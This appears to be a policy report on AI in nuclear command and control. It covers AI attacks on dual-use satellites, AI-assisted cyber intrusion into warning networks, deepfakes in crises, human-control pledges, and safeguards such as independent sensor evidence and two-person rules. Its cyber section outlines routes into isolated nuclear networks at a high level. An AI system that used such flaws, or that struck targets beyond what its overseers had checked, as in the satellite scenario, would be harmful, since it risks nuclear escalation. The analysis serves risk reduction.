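Lin imagines a future war in which a military lets AI attack satellites by non-nuclear means. The satellites help conventional forces track and aim at targets, but some also serve nuclear forces. The country losing them may conclude that its enemy is trying to blind it before a nuclear attack. It then has a reason to raise its alert level, or to use its nuclear weapons while its communications still work, even though its enemy only wanted to stop conventional missiles.

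There is no documented case of this, and a human commander could make the same mistake. AI would add to the danger mainly by acting faster. A commander who wanted to destroy ten satellites would probably have to consult lawyers, intelligence officers and political leaders, and one of them might ask what else the satellites did. A program with authority to attack could destroy all ten before anyone asked. It could also choose targets only for their value in the conventional war, if its developers did not know about the targets' nuclear role or had left it out of the program.

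The risk is greater when a country has few satellites. CSIS counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit, so an attack that disabled one would remove a third of them, and China would have trouble treating that as a minor incident.

Fear of losing mobile missiles could lead to the same outcome. Lalwani says a country hiding its launchers in a crisis might attack the satellites searching for them to open gaps in coverage. If those satellites also supported the other side's nuclear forces, the other side could mistake this attempt to protect a retaliatory force for the start of a first strike.

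Fetter and Sankaran expect large groups of small satellites in low orbit to replace the few large ones that now provide warning and nuclear communications. A country could then lose a few of its hundreds of satellites without losing either function. The benefit would be smaller if the same satellites also guided conventional weapons, because an enemy would have a military reason to attack the whole group. Governments could use separate satellites for nuclear and conventional missions, or require a senior officer to approve any attack on a satellite with a possible nuclear role.

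A rule about AI in a country's own NC3 would not cover Lin's scenario, because the attacking program belongs to that country's conventional forces. A rule against attacking other countries' NC3 could cover it, if states were willing to reveal which satellites their nuclear forces use.

### Breaking into nuclear networks

Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to threaten nuclear command from outside, and the hardest to assess. An attacker might disable warning systems or delay launch orders, which would give it more time to destroy the enemy's missiles. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack a warning system outright, but he argues that software flaws like those Anthropic's Mythos model has found could let an attacker confuse or delay one.

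An AI model that can break into ordinary company networks would probably have a much harder time with nuclear ones. Militaries can cut their most sensitive networks off from the internet, so malicious code has to arrive in some other way, perhaps in a software update or on a technician's laptop. Once inside, the code can't easily send information out, so an AI model outside can't correct its mistakes by trial and error. Some nuclear equipment is also so old or unusual that an attacker can't buy a copy to practise on. Tampering with something a supplier delivers is probably one of the more realistic ways in.

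Winter-Levy adds three obstacles. A state's nuclear networks are probably among its best defended, with backups that run on different software. The attacker would need to stay inside the network for a long time, which increases the chance of discovery. It also couldn't test its code on the real network without risking that the test would look like a first strike, so it would have to rely on a model of the network built from incomplete intelligence.

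These are good reasons to doubt that a cyberattack could disarm a nuclear power, but they do less to rule out a misunderstanding. Suppose American technicians find foreign code in a system that carries warning data. The code may be there only to spy, or may not work, but they can't be sure, and a president in a crisis could assume the worst. If AI makes intrusions easier, more groups will attempt them, including some that don't know what the network is for. An intruder might also break into a power supplier or telephone company that NC3 depends on, without touching a military computer.

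States can use AI to find and fix their own software flaws before an enemy finds them, and nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it. Backup arrangements for retaliation, such as Britain's sealed letters to submarine commanders, also reduce what an enemy would gain by disabling a command network. Keeping AI out of NC3 would remove one possible target but wouldn't stop an outsider from using AI to get in. Preventing cyber operations against NC3, as the Rome declaration requests, would address this danger.

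### Forgeries in a crisis

AI can now produce convincing video, speech and photographs. In a crisis, somebody might publish a fake recording of one country's leader ordering an attack, or fake pictures of its missile trucks leaving their base. If a rival believed the fake and raised its alert level, the first country would detect those preparations and respond with its own, and within hours each could have real evidence that the other was getting ready for war.

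No AI forgery is publicly known to have changed a nuclear alert. The nearest documented example did not involve AI. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it sent troops to Syria. The New York Times reported that Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The episode shows that a senior official of a nuclear-armed state can react in public before anyone has checked the facts, although the two countries were not in a crisis and a tweet is far less serious than a launch order.

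A forged launch order would be much less likely to work, because American missile crews check orders against codes they already hold, which even a perfect imitation of the president's voice wouldn't include. Forgeries are more likely to fool the president, the advisers and the public, who receive information from many sources without such codes. Leaders who have seen several fakes during a crisis may also dismiss a real message in which their opponent offers to pull back.

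The best defence against forged evidence is to check it against a source the forger doesn't control. A government can compare a picture of missile trucks with its own satellite images, or call the other capital on a hotline that both sides have tested in advance. This takes time, which leaders usually have in a slow crisis but not after a missile warning.

Rules that keep a person in charge of nuclear decisions would not prevent such a deception, because the person is the one being deceived. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that states have not agreed on a definition of keeping a human in the loop. Even if they did, a leader with full control over the launch decision could still order a launch because of a fake video.

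## Is the coupling of AI and nuclear weapons inevitable?

Some coupling has already happened. Leaders will also almost certainly receive intelligence that AI has processed outside the nuclear command network (NC3). AI is likely to be used in missile warning and in advice to leaders, but a government could still refuse it. Giving a machine authority to launch is not inevitable, although the arguments for this conclusion are stronger for the first nuclear weapon used in a war than for later ones.

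In Angry Planet, Gault summarizes what about a dozen people told him in Chicago without distinguishing between these possibilities. The group blog Lawyers, Guns and Money, where Cheryl Rofer writes about nuclear weapons, published the objection that "mixing" and "inevitable" are both vague. Jon Wolfsthal, one of the specialists in Chicago, similarly complained that "nobody really knows what AI is", according to PC Gamer's account of Gault's WIRED article.

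### Four predictions under one name

Someone who calls the coupling inevitable might be predicting any of these:

- Some AI will operate somewhere in the nuclear enterprise, including its offices and workshops.
- AI will help to detect attacks or advise leaders inside NC3.
- AI will process intelligence outside NC3, and the results will reach leaders in a nuclear crisis.
- A machine will have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

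The prediction that some AI will be used somewhere in nuclear weapons systems came true long ago. Rautenbach writes in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022) that automation and basic AI have been part of these systems for decades. Even the auto-complete in Lin's example would fulfill the prediction, and we can infer almost nothing from it about the risk of nuclear war.

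Sources disagree about how far militaries have brought AI into nuclear warning and advice. The Arms Control Association describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI tools into nuclear command and control as well as conventional forces. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state even intends to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its formal decision procedures. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

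Both statements seem too strong. General Cotton had announced a year earlier that Strategic Command was developing AI decision support, which looks like intent, unless Shanahan doesn't count tools for staff as "direct" or "formal". The talk of a race goes further than the public record supports, since that record is mostly plans and wishes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls AI's role in nuclear operations "an emerging reality", but the only examples it names are the conventional wars in Ukraine and Iran.

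Shanahan himself expects AI to enter NC3 over the next decade, and he is probably right. But the Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and AI can enter each one only if somebody writes a requirement, pays for the software and approves it. A government that wanted to keep AI out of its warning centres would therefore have many chances to do so.

AI-processed intelligence could reach nuclear decision-makers from outside the nuclear command system. Shanahan calls this indirect integration "all but certain", and it is the case where the word "inevitable" comes closest to being fair. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, noted that the US military already used AI to process satellite images and drone video, and presumed that it would also support intelligence analysis bearing on nuclear use. The New Republic points to "left of launch" operations,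 which aim to predict or prevent a missile launch, and traces the term to a 2014 memo between the Army and Navy chiefs about missile defence. Reports from such AI software could reach the president in a nuclear crisis even if the military had bought it for conventional defence.

The coupling is hard to prevent because it can happen without anyone deciding to put AI into nuclear command. To prevent it, a government would have to keep AI out of its intelligence agencies altogether, giving up the benefits in conventional war, or sort every report by how it was produced. Shanahan's more modest proposal is that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. That wouldn't keep AI out, but a president would know when to ask for the original evidence.

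The United Nations University calls the Soviet Union the only country to have pursued fully automated nuclear command, but published accounts of its Perimeter system include at least one person in the process. Pranay Vaddi pointed out on ChinaTalk that the United States could have fed a war plan into a computer and let it do the rest "a while ago, really, without AI". The available technology has therefore not been enough to make countries give a machine launch authority.

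AI's role after a first nuclear strike is less clear. Chris McGuire, who wants a bright line around the initial decision, said on the same programme that once nuclear weapons have been launched, AI would probably make a great many decisions, potentially including some about using more of them. Vaddi imagined a president approving a single plan to destroy China's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would find and strike their targets without further approval. A president could then keep the decision to start a nuclear war while machines decided on most of the strikes. Vaddi was thinking about 30 years ahead, and said that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now.

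### Like electricity

Bob Latiff, a former Air Force major general who sits on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, gives the most quoted reason for inevitability, that AI is "like electricity" and is "going to find its way into everything". Lin explains the comparison by arguing that machine learning is another way of programming a computer and the nuclear enterprise uses computers everywhere, so AI could be used throughout it.

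Latiff's comparison of AI to electricity is a good argument that AI will turn up in ordinary military equipment, since the military buys much of its software from companies that are already adding AI to their products. But it gives little reason to expect AI in any particular function, especially one that a government has a strong reason to protect. Electricity reached every missile silo, but engineers still decided which circuits could fire a missile.

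Agahi says that American nuclear modernisation makes the question of how to integrate AI increasingly relevant. Some of the old computers could not have run a neural network, so replacing them removes a practical obstacle, but it doesn't determine what the new ones will run. For example, Depp and Scharre report that the B-21 bomber will be able to fly some missions without a crew, yet the general in charge of the bombers wanted people aboard whenever it carried nuclear weapons.

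Replacement also happens gradually. Depp and Scharre warn of "creeping automation", in which many small additions change a system without anyone deciding to change it. AI seems more likely to enter warning and advice this way than through a single decision by a president. An official might approve a tool that sorts sensor data, then an update that ranks the results, then one that recommends a response, and find each step reasonable.

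### Is there too little time to do without it?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, says that hypersonic glide weapons cut the time for a decision from roughly 15–30 minutes to less than 10, because they manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them. That is probably too pessimistic for a long-range weapon, because satellites can still detect the rocket that launches the glider. The time between radar confirmation and impact does shrink, so leaders would spend more of the half hour relying on a single type of sensor.

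Lack of time is a reason to use AI, but also a reason not to, because it leaves less chance to check the output. When Lowther and McGiffin proposed an American "dead hand", arguing that time was running out, even the Pentagon official in charge of promoting military AI was sceptical. A CSIS commentary concluded that their solution was wrong, though they might be right about the problem.

Speed could also add pressure indirectly. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a state that fears losing a conventional war so quickly that its leaders would have no time to consider nuclear weapons. Such a state might adopt launch on warning or authorize its commanders in advance to fire, neither of which requires AI in nuclear command.

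### Why states might hold back

The strongest argument that the coupling is avoidable concerns launch authority. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders usually trust their own judgement and wouldn't let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone start a nuclear war. Authoritarian rulers have even less reason to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch. McGuire's experience at the White House fits this argument. He remembers that when he suggested in 2021 that the United States should promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions, Defense Department officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that.

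The commentary also claims that leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice. This is less convincing, because a leader who distrusts chatbots may still trust a general whose staff used one. Leaders' vanity is a much better safeguard against AI making the final decision than against AI shaping the briefing that comes before it. Some commanders apparently want such tools. Futurism, relaying a Politico report, quotes someone who has heard combatant commanders ask for help drawing on all the results of a war game during a crisis.

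Armed forces also tend to adopt new technology slowly where failure would be disastrous. The Texas National Security Review article says that the difficulty of fully testing AI in critical systems is a key obstacle to its adoption by the American military. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's People's Liberation Army, none of which involved using AI for nuclear decisions. This is some evidence of slow adoption because the sample is large, but the study could include only published requests, and the army would be very unlikely to publish one for a nuclear command project.

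AI Frontiers adds that nuclear forces have less use for AI than conventional ones. It compares conventional targeting to finding a needle in a moving haystack, and a nuclear strike to setting fire to a haystack in a field. The argument holds for cities and silos, but not for the missile trucks that Russia and China can hide in forests. Vaddi thinks better tracking of those trucks could reduce the number of warheads needed.

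Finally, the United States has rejected automation before. In the 1980s, while the Pentagon was developing the "Star Wars" missile shield, Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences, as Depp and Scharre recount. Congress required this even though automation is easier to justify for missile defence than for retaliation, because an interceptor that fires late is useless, while a submarine can retaliate days after an attack.

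The B-21 is weaker evidence because, as Depp and Scharre point out, keeping a crew aboard for nuclear missions was never official policy. General Robin Rand, who then led Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop" for those missions. Depp and Scharre want a formal ban on nuclear weapons aboard drones meant to return. Unlike a missile, which is launched to attack, a drone can patrol with a nuclear weapon before anyone has decided to use it, and may then stop responding. In 2017 a small Army drone lost contact with its operators in southern Arizona and flew more than 600 miles to Denver.

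Russia has been less reluctant. Besides keeping Perimeter, it has been developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo that could in principle go on patrol. The record therefore shows that states can exercise restraint, but not that all of them will. McGuire attributes the difference to Russian leaders' distrust of their own people. Russia may also want to make its threats more convincing, a motive that Schwartz and Horowitz studied.

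### What if a rival moves first?

Futurism also reports that some specialists fear the American commitment to human control will weaken as Russia and China put AI into their own command systems.

Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to adopt AI for nuclear warning and advice or hold back. The payoffs are illustrative rather than measured. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one adopts, it gets 4 for its advantage and the other gets 1. If both adopt, their advantages cancel out and each gets 2. An adopter also loses c for the risk of accidents in its own system, such as a false alarm that its officers believe. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first.

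| | B holds back | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 − c |
| **A adopts** | 4 − c, 1 | 2 − c, 2 − c |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 − c by adopting. If B adopts, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 − c by adopting. In both cases, adopting is better for A if c is below 1, and holding back is better if c is above 1.

B's choice therefore affects how well A does, but not which option A should take. In this game, a state should adopt AI if it thinks its own software is safe enough and refrain if it doesn't, whatever it expects its rival to do. This counts against the argument that a state must adopt AI because its rival will.

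If c is below 1 for both states, both adopt and get 2 − c each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The two states may also judge the risk differently. If A estimates its c at 0.5 and B estimates its own at 1.5, A adopts and gets 3.5, while B holds back and gets 1.

So the outcome depends on what states believe about their own accident risk, and those beliefs can be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a common life cycle in which people overestimate how well a new technology works during an early period of hype, and later may trust it less than it deserves. The next table applies each mistake to the game, assuming both states make the same one.

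| True cost | Cost both states believe | What they do | What each really gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Adopt | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 (hype) | Adopt | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 (excessive caution) | Hold back | 3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | Hold back | 3 |

Hype about AI gives the worst result. Excessive caution leaves both states better off than even an accurate estimate would, because it keeps them out of a contest that neither can win. This is true only when one state's benefit from AI comes mostly at the other's expense. If better warning software would prevent false alarms for both sides, too much caution could do harm.

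### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that being the only adopter is a large advantage, which is doubtful in nuclear matters. AI Frontiers notes that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, since a state needs only enough surviving weapons to make an attack a terrible idea. That remains true even if a rival gets faster briefings.

Suppose a lone adopter gained no advantage and got 3 − c instead of 4 − c, with the other payoffs unchanged and c at 0.5. A then does better by holding back if B holds back (3 against 2.5) and by adopting if B adopts (1.5 against 1). The rivalry argument works here as its supporters describe it, because each state's best choice depends on what the other does. But mutual restraint is now stable as long as each side believes that the other is restrained, and a false rumour could be enough to end it. During the 1950s, Americans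 believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", and the Soviet lead was a myth both times.

The pressure to adopt AI also depends on how secure a state already feels. The Texas National Security Review article argues that a state confident of its ability to retaliate has less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. By that reasoning, the pressure should be weaker on the United States, which has submarines at sea, than on a country with a few missiles that a neighbour might destroy in one attack. Anything that makes retaliatory forces easier to find would increase the pressure.

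The game also leaves out the harm that one state's accidents can do to another. A false alarm in Moscow could destroy Chicago, and McGuire says that accident-prone systems in other countries are "very bad for us". Suppose each state that adopts also lowers its rival's payoff by one point. The threshold for adopting would stay at 1, because a state can't escape that harm by changing its own choice, but the payoff when both adopt would fall from 2 − c to 1 − c. States that consider only their own risk will therefore adopt more than is good for them jointly.

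The game is also played only once, while real rivals watch each other for decades. With c at 0.5, a state that breaks a mutual restraint gains half a point in the first round. If its rival then adopts as well, the first state loses a point and a half in every later round. A government that cares about the future should therefore keep to the restraint, provided it expects its rival to detect a breach. Detection is far from assured with software, because satellites can't photograph a new program as they can a new silo.

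Perhaps the most misleading simplification is to treat a state as making a single choice between adopting AI and holding back. The consequences differ by use, so a state can use AI to predict worn parts, where an accident would do little harm and the rival loses nothing, and refuse to use it for advising the president. A state is also not a single player. The officer who wants the software, the company that sells it and the president who would have to rely on it in a crisis bear different shares of the risk, and the people who choose a system may not be the ones who would have to trust it.

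### "Unless there is very strong pressure"

NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports that Daniel Holz, the astrophysicist who helped start the Chicago assembly, worries that integration is inevitable "in some sense" unless there is very strong pressure against it. He calls the prospect terrifying.

The claim that integration will happen unless there is enough pressure against it fits the evidence better than the claim that it is inevitable. A sceptic could say the conditional claim can never be proved wrong, because any integration could be blamed on too little pressure, but the condition makes it a warning instead of a forecast. Congress applied pressure of this kind in the 1980s through a binding rule about one function. Shanahan reaches nearly the same view from inside the military. He expects a state to become more likely to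 put AI directly into nuclear command if there are no agreements or established norms.

In the game, pressure would have to make a state expect greater drawbacks from adopting, or a smaller advantage. A public record of how often the software fails in tests could increase the expected drawbacks, as could a law that made a named official accountable for the system. Calling integration inevitable has the opposite effect, because an official who believes it has little reason to ask whether a particular purchase is worth the risk.

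The pressure also has to reach the people who approve the small purchases, which may not happen in the United States. Wolfsthal told Politico that, as far as he and his colleagues could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into nuclear command, control and communications.

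## What does human control require, and which states have promised it?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. None of the promises is a treaty, and most concern the decision to launch, which leaves governments free to use AI in the warnings and advice that come before it. A leader could keep nearly any of these promises while approving a recommendation that nobody had been able to check. Real control requires people to have at least some evidence that has not passed through the software, and enough time to use it.

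### What the promises say

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the wording quoted below. The last column is an interpretation, because governments have not explained in detail what their words cover.

| Government and date | Key words | Do they cover warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Unclear |
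| United States, United Kingdom and France, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use | Yes, through "informing" |
| United States, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start and stop nuclear use | Yes, through "informing" |
| United States and China, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
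| China, November 2025 | People take "the ultimate responsibility", and "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Probably not |
| Russia, spring 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (unofficial translation) | Possibly, because "field" is broad |
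| Pakistan, in a statement to the UN | Supports "retaining meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Probably not |

In 2021, an American commission on AI recommended affirming that only humans can authorise nuclear use. The three Western governments promised more, because their commitment also covers actions "critical" to informing the leader. But each government decides which actions are critical, so an official could argue that software which removes false missile tracks only cleans the data and falls outside the promise.

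Another gap in the American promise is that it covers decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear use but does not explicitly cover decisions in between, such as whether to fire again. Chris McGuire expected many of AI's decisions to come at that stage.

### How firm are they?

The United States made its promise of October 2022 in a Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out one administration's policy and which the next can abandon. In March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators that he planned no formal new review and thought the declaratory policy of the first Trump term "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026). His remarks cast doubt on the 2022 document but did not reject its promise of a human in the loop, since declaratory policy mostly concerns when a country might use nuclear weapons. Two months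 later, in its report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the administration undertook to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, so administrations of both parties have now made the promise.

A change in US nuclear strategy may put pressure on human control. The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that Colby and Admiral Correll of Strategic Command are leading a review that will give more weight to limited strikes with tactical weapons. More limited options would mean more plans to compare in a crisis, which could make software that proposes options more attractive. By law, the Pentagon must report to Congress on new guidance for using nuclear weapons before it takes effect, so members will have a chance to ask what it says about AI.

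Britain made its own promise in a defence strategy paper, and France cited the joint text again in its report for the 2026 conference. The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, records no withdrawal by either. But governments can drop a promise without announcing it. Kimball points out that the original draft of a 2023 American declaration on military AI included the joint text's sentence about nuclear weapons, and the current version does not.

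The understanding between Biden and Xi is weaker in form than any of these, because it consists of a sentence in each government's account of their meeting. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) says it is unclear whether either country has acted on it. Xi had a chance to develop it on 19 November 2026, when he met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders repeated that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) notes that the dialogue has no date, venue or agenda. Neither the statement nor the promise mentions AI, although The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed that AI guardrails were good.

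Of the five nuclear states that the NPT recognises, Russia made its statement most recently. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on Russia's report to the conference, describes the passage as encouraging and as the first known Russian statement of its kind. In December 2024 Russia had told the UN that human control was an important constraint on weapons with AI, but it opposed writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not clearly define the phrase. The objection is fair, but it is also convenient for a government that wants no outside limits. Russia could probably keep Perimeter and still claim to meet its promise, because the general staff has to switch the system on and at least one person remains in the bunker.

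Pakistan urges all "nuclear-weapon states" to endorse human control. The NPT uses that term only for the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, so Pakistan's call may not commit Pakistan itself. However, Pakistan has endorsed the statement from a 2024 summit in Seoul that human control of nuclear weapons is "especially crucial".

The Arms Control Association's list has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to make a public promise about controlling them. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system, but does not specify whether a machine or an officer with standing orders would launch it.

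### What American law requires

In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section lists three things to protect: how the weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. A positive action is something a person must do before a launch can proceed, such as turning a key.

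Advocates have made this section of the FY2025 NDAA sound stronger than it is. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* describes it as directing that nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control, a phrase that does not appear in the passage it quotes. AGORA, a database of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", which usually means an opinion without legal force. The policy sentence uses "should" and sets no test for whether a system complies. It covers carrying out the president's decision but not the information behind that decision, so it is narrower than the administration's own promise. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, acknowledges in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications.

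The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI. DefenseScoop (2025) reported from the bill that the resulting strategy must assess whether humans can override AI through technical or other controls. That assessment would be useful for nuclear command, but it covers military AI in general. *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?*, the Federation of American Scientists' survey of the act's notable nuclear provisions, covers missiles, bombers and new warheads but lists nothing on AI.

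Congress may adopt a firmer rule. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill for fiscal year 2027 with a framework for military AI that stresses human judgement, while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the bill would ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, though a tracker's summary is weak evidence of what a bill contains. The bill had probably not become law by 19 November, when the Congressional Research Service was still citing the committee's version. Such a ban would turn a promise that presidents can drop into a rule that they cannot drop alone, but it would apply only to the last step, the decision to launch.

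### Is there still no Pentagon guidance?

Politico also quoted a senior official as saying that the administration supported human control over nuclear weapons, according to Al-Sibai's *Experts Concerned AI Is Going to Start a Nuclear War*. That does not answer Wolfsthal's point about the lack of standing guidance on where AI may be used and on what conditions.

Wolfsthal's remark probably still holds for public guidance. The May 2026 report to the NPT conference repeats the principle, but an officer deciding whether to buy a program could not tell from it what is allowed. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, which cites research from as late as February 2026, says that current American AI policy does not address nuclear command. Classified instructions may exist, and his wording allowed for that.

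The gap is more serious now than when he pointed it out. According to Kimball, Correll told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to Strategic Command's mission. Correll was describing the analysis of large data streams, which may or may not include warning data. Either way, the command that runs the nuclear forces says it depends on AI, and no public rule defines the limits of that use.

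### One assessment, one option

Suppose it is minute 14 of Blair's timetable. A program has merged the satellite and radar data and calculates a 97 per cent chance that 40 missiles are on their way. It recommends one response, a strike on the enemy's remaining silos. The head of Strategic Command reads the estimate and the recommendation to the president, who has three minutes to decide.

The president asks whether the radars agree with the satellites. The general can't say, because the software has already combined their readings. The president asks what else might explain the readings, but the general has only the software's score. Preparing another option would take longer than the time remaining.

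Nothing will launch without the president's order, and the president can still refuse to give it. But refusing means risking the silos and the capital on the chance that the program is wrong, with no particular reason to think it is. Most people would find that very hard, even if they had no tendency to trust machines too much.

This arrangement does not clearly break any promise in the table, because a human made the decision and a general helped inform it. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop was written for weapons. It requires an operator to select and authorise targets, so it does not apply to software that classifies satellite readings. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) found more generally that none of the main international initiatives dealt adequately with AI that supports decisions. War on the Rocks likewise warned that ruling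 out a machine takeover does little to prevent unintended launches.

Meaningful human control also requires that the person have the time, information and authority to reject the machine's suggestion, and the president in this case has the authority but lacks the time and information.

### How much does a human check add?

A rough calculation shows why information is essential. In the earlier example of two sensor channels that share one AI model, an alarm had about a 1.9 per cent chance of being real. Now add a person who must approve the alarm before anyone acts on it. Let a be the chance that this person approves a real alarm, and b the chance of approving a false one. Then

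odds that an approved alarm is real = odds before approval × (a ÷ b)

If the person sees only the program's output, they can't tell a real alarm from a false one with the same score and have to treat both alike. In that case a equals b, and the odds don't change. The other values of a and b in the table are invented to show the size of the effect.

| Who approves the alarm | a | b | Chance that an approved alarm is real |
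|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sees only the verdict | Any value | Same as a | 1.9% |
| Someone with other evidence who usually defers to the program | 95% | 80% | 2.2% |
| Someone who uses the other evidence well | 95% | 5% | 27% |
| Two such people with separate evidence, who must both agree | 90% | 0.25% | 87% |

The person in the first row may be intelligent, calm and fully in charge, but adds nothing to the accuracy of the decision. This is an extreme case, because a real president would know something about the world, such as whether relations with Russia were tense. The second row is nearly as bad, so giving people evidence is not enough if they don't use it. A human check alone can't make up for a poor warning system. Even the careful person in the third row would more often than not be approving a false alarm, because false alarms are so much more common than attacks.

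### Evidence the software has not touched

*AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature in the November issue of the Arms Control Association's journal, Arms Control Today, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards". The same issue carried a second feature, *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration Into Nuclear Weapons Operations*.

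The president, or more realistically the officers advising the president, would need a source of information that bypasses the program. The simplest way to provide one is to apply the existing two-sensor rule so that satellite and radar reports reach the conference separately as well as merged. Lin similarly counts an independent safeguard among the signs of a lower-risk use. Separate reports take longer to read than one score, but a general could still say "satellites yes, radars no" in two seconds.

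They would also need to know what the AI had changed. From the disclosure Shanahan proposes, the president would know to be careful, but not about what. A more useful record would list the tracks the program removed or added and the options it left out. Nobody could read a long list at minute 14, so the warning teams would have to watch it continuously and report only a change large enough to reverse the result.

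More time to decide has to come mainly from policy. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network calls time the most valuable resource in a nuclear crisis and says these technologies can erode it. In Blair's timetable, faster software would give the president at most three extra minutes. A country that gave up launch on warning would gain hours or days, which is partly why Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation. For the president with one assessment, giving up launch on warning would probably do more than all the other safeguards together. Governments have also resisted it longer than any other safeguard, and a state whose few missiles might not survive a first strike would find it harder to accept than the United States, which has submarines.

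### Someone whose job is to disagree

The second row of the calculation describes a person who has good evidence and defers anyway. One remedy is to assign an officer in each warning centre to argue that an alarm is false. The officer would see the raw sensor data and have a fixed half minute to speak on the call with the president. Without a fixed turn, a junior officer might never interrupt a four-star general who was reading out a 97 per cent score.

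The role requires training because the officer has to argue well. An officer who says "it could be a fault" at every alarm soon loses influence. One who has practised on the cases from 1979 and 1980 might ask whether a test is running or whether other command posts have the same figures. The officer must also be free to say that the alarm looks real, or colleagues will discount any objection as scripted.

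Requiring a second person to approve the use of nuclear weapons would help for a similar reason. American missile crews already work under a two-person rule, so that no officer can launch alone, and the Chicago signatories wanted a similar rule for the decision itself. In the calculation, requiring two people to agree raises the chance that an approved alarm is real from 27 to 87 per cent, but only if their evidence is separate. If both read the same screen, they will tend to make the same mistake, and the gain may nearly vanish. A second AI model should therefore not count as the second person, however different its design.

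The rule also has drawbacks. If each of two people rejects one real warning in 20, together they will reject about one in ten. The officers Blair describes bring in whichever advisers they can reach, so in a surprise attack there may be no second person on the line. Governments would have to decide beforehand whether the president could act alone in that case.

### What happens if nobody is sure?

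Under a safe fallback, decided in advance, nobody launches on the warning if the program fails, the sensors disagree or the second person can't be found. The country relies instead on forces that can retaliate later. Crews also need to practise working with the AI switched off, because a fallback that exists only in a manual would probably fail when it was needed.

Kimball proposes automated "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block any action leading to nuclear use unless a human had approved it. Gryazin wants several layers of them, so that an AI tool can't reach data or functions outside its authorised role. These are good protection against a program that acts by itself, but they wouldn't help if a bad assessment led a president to approve nuclear use, because that approval would open the firebreak. A government with excellent firebreaks could therefore wrongly believe that it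 had solved the whole problem of human control.

### Testing the people as well as the software

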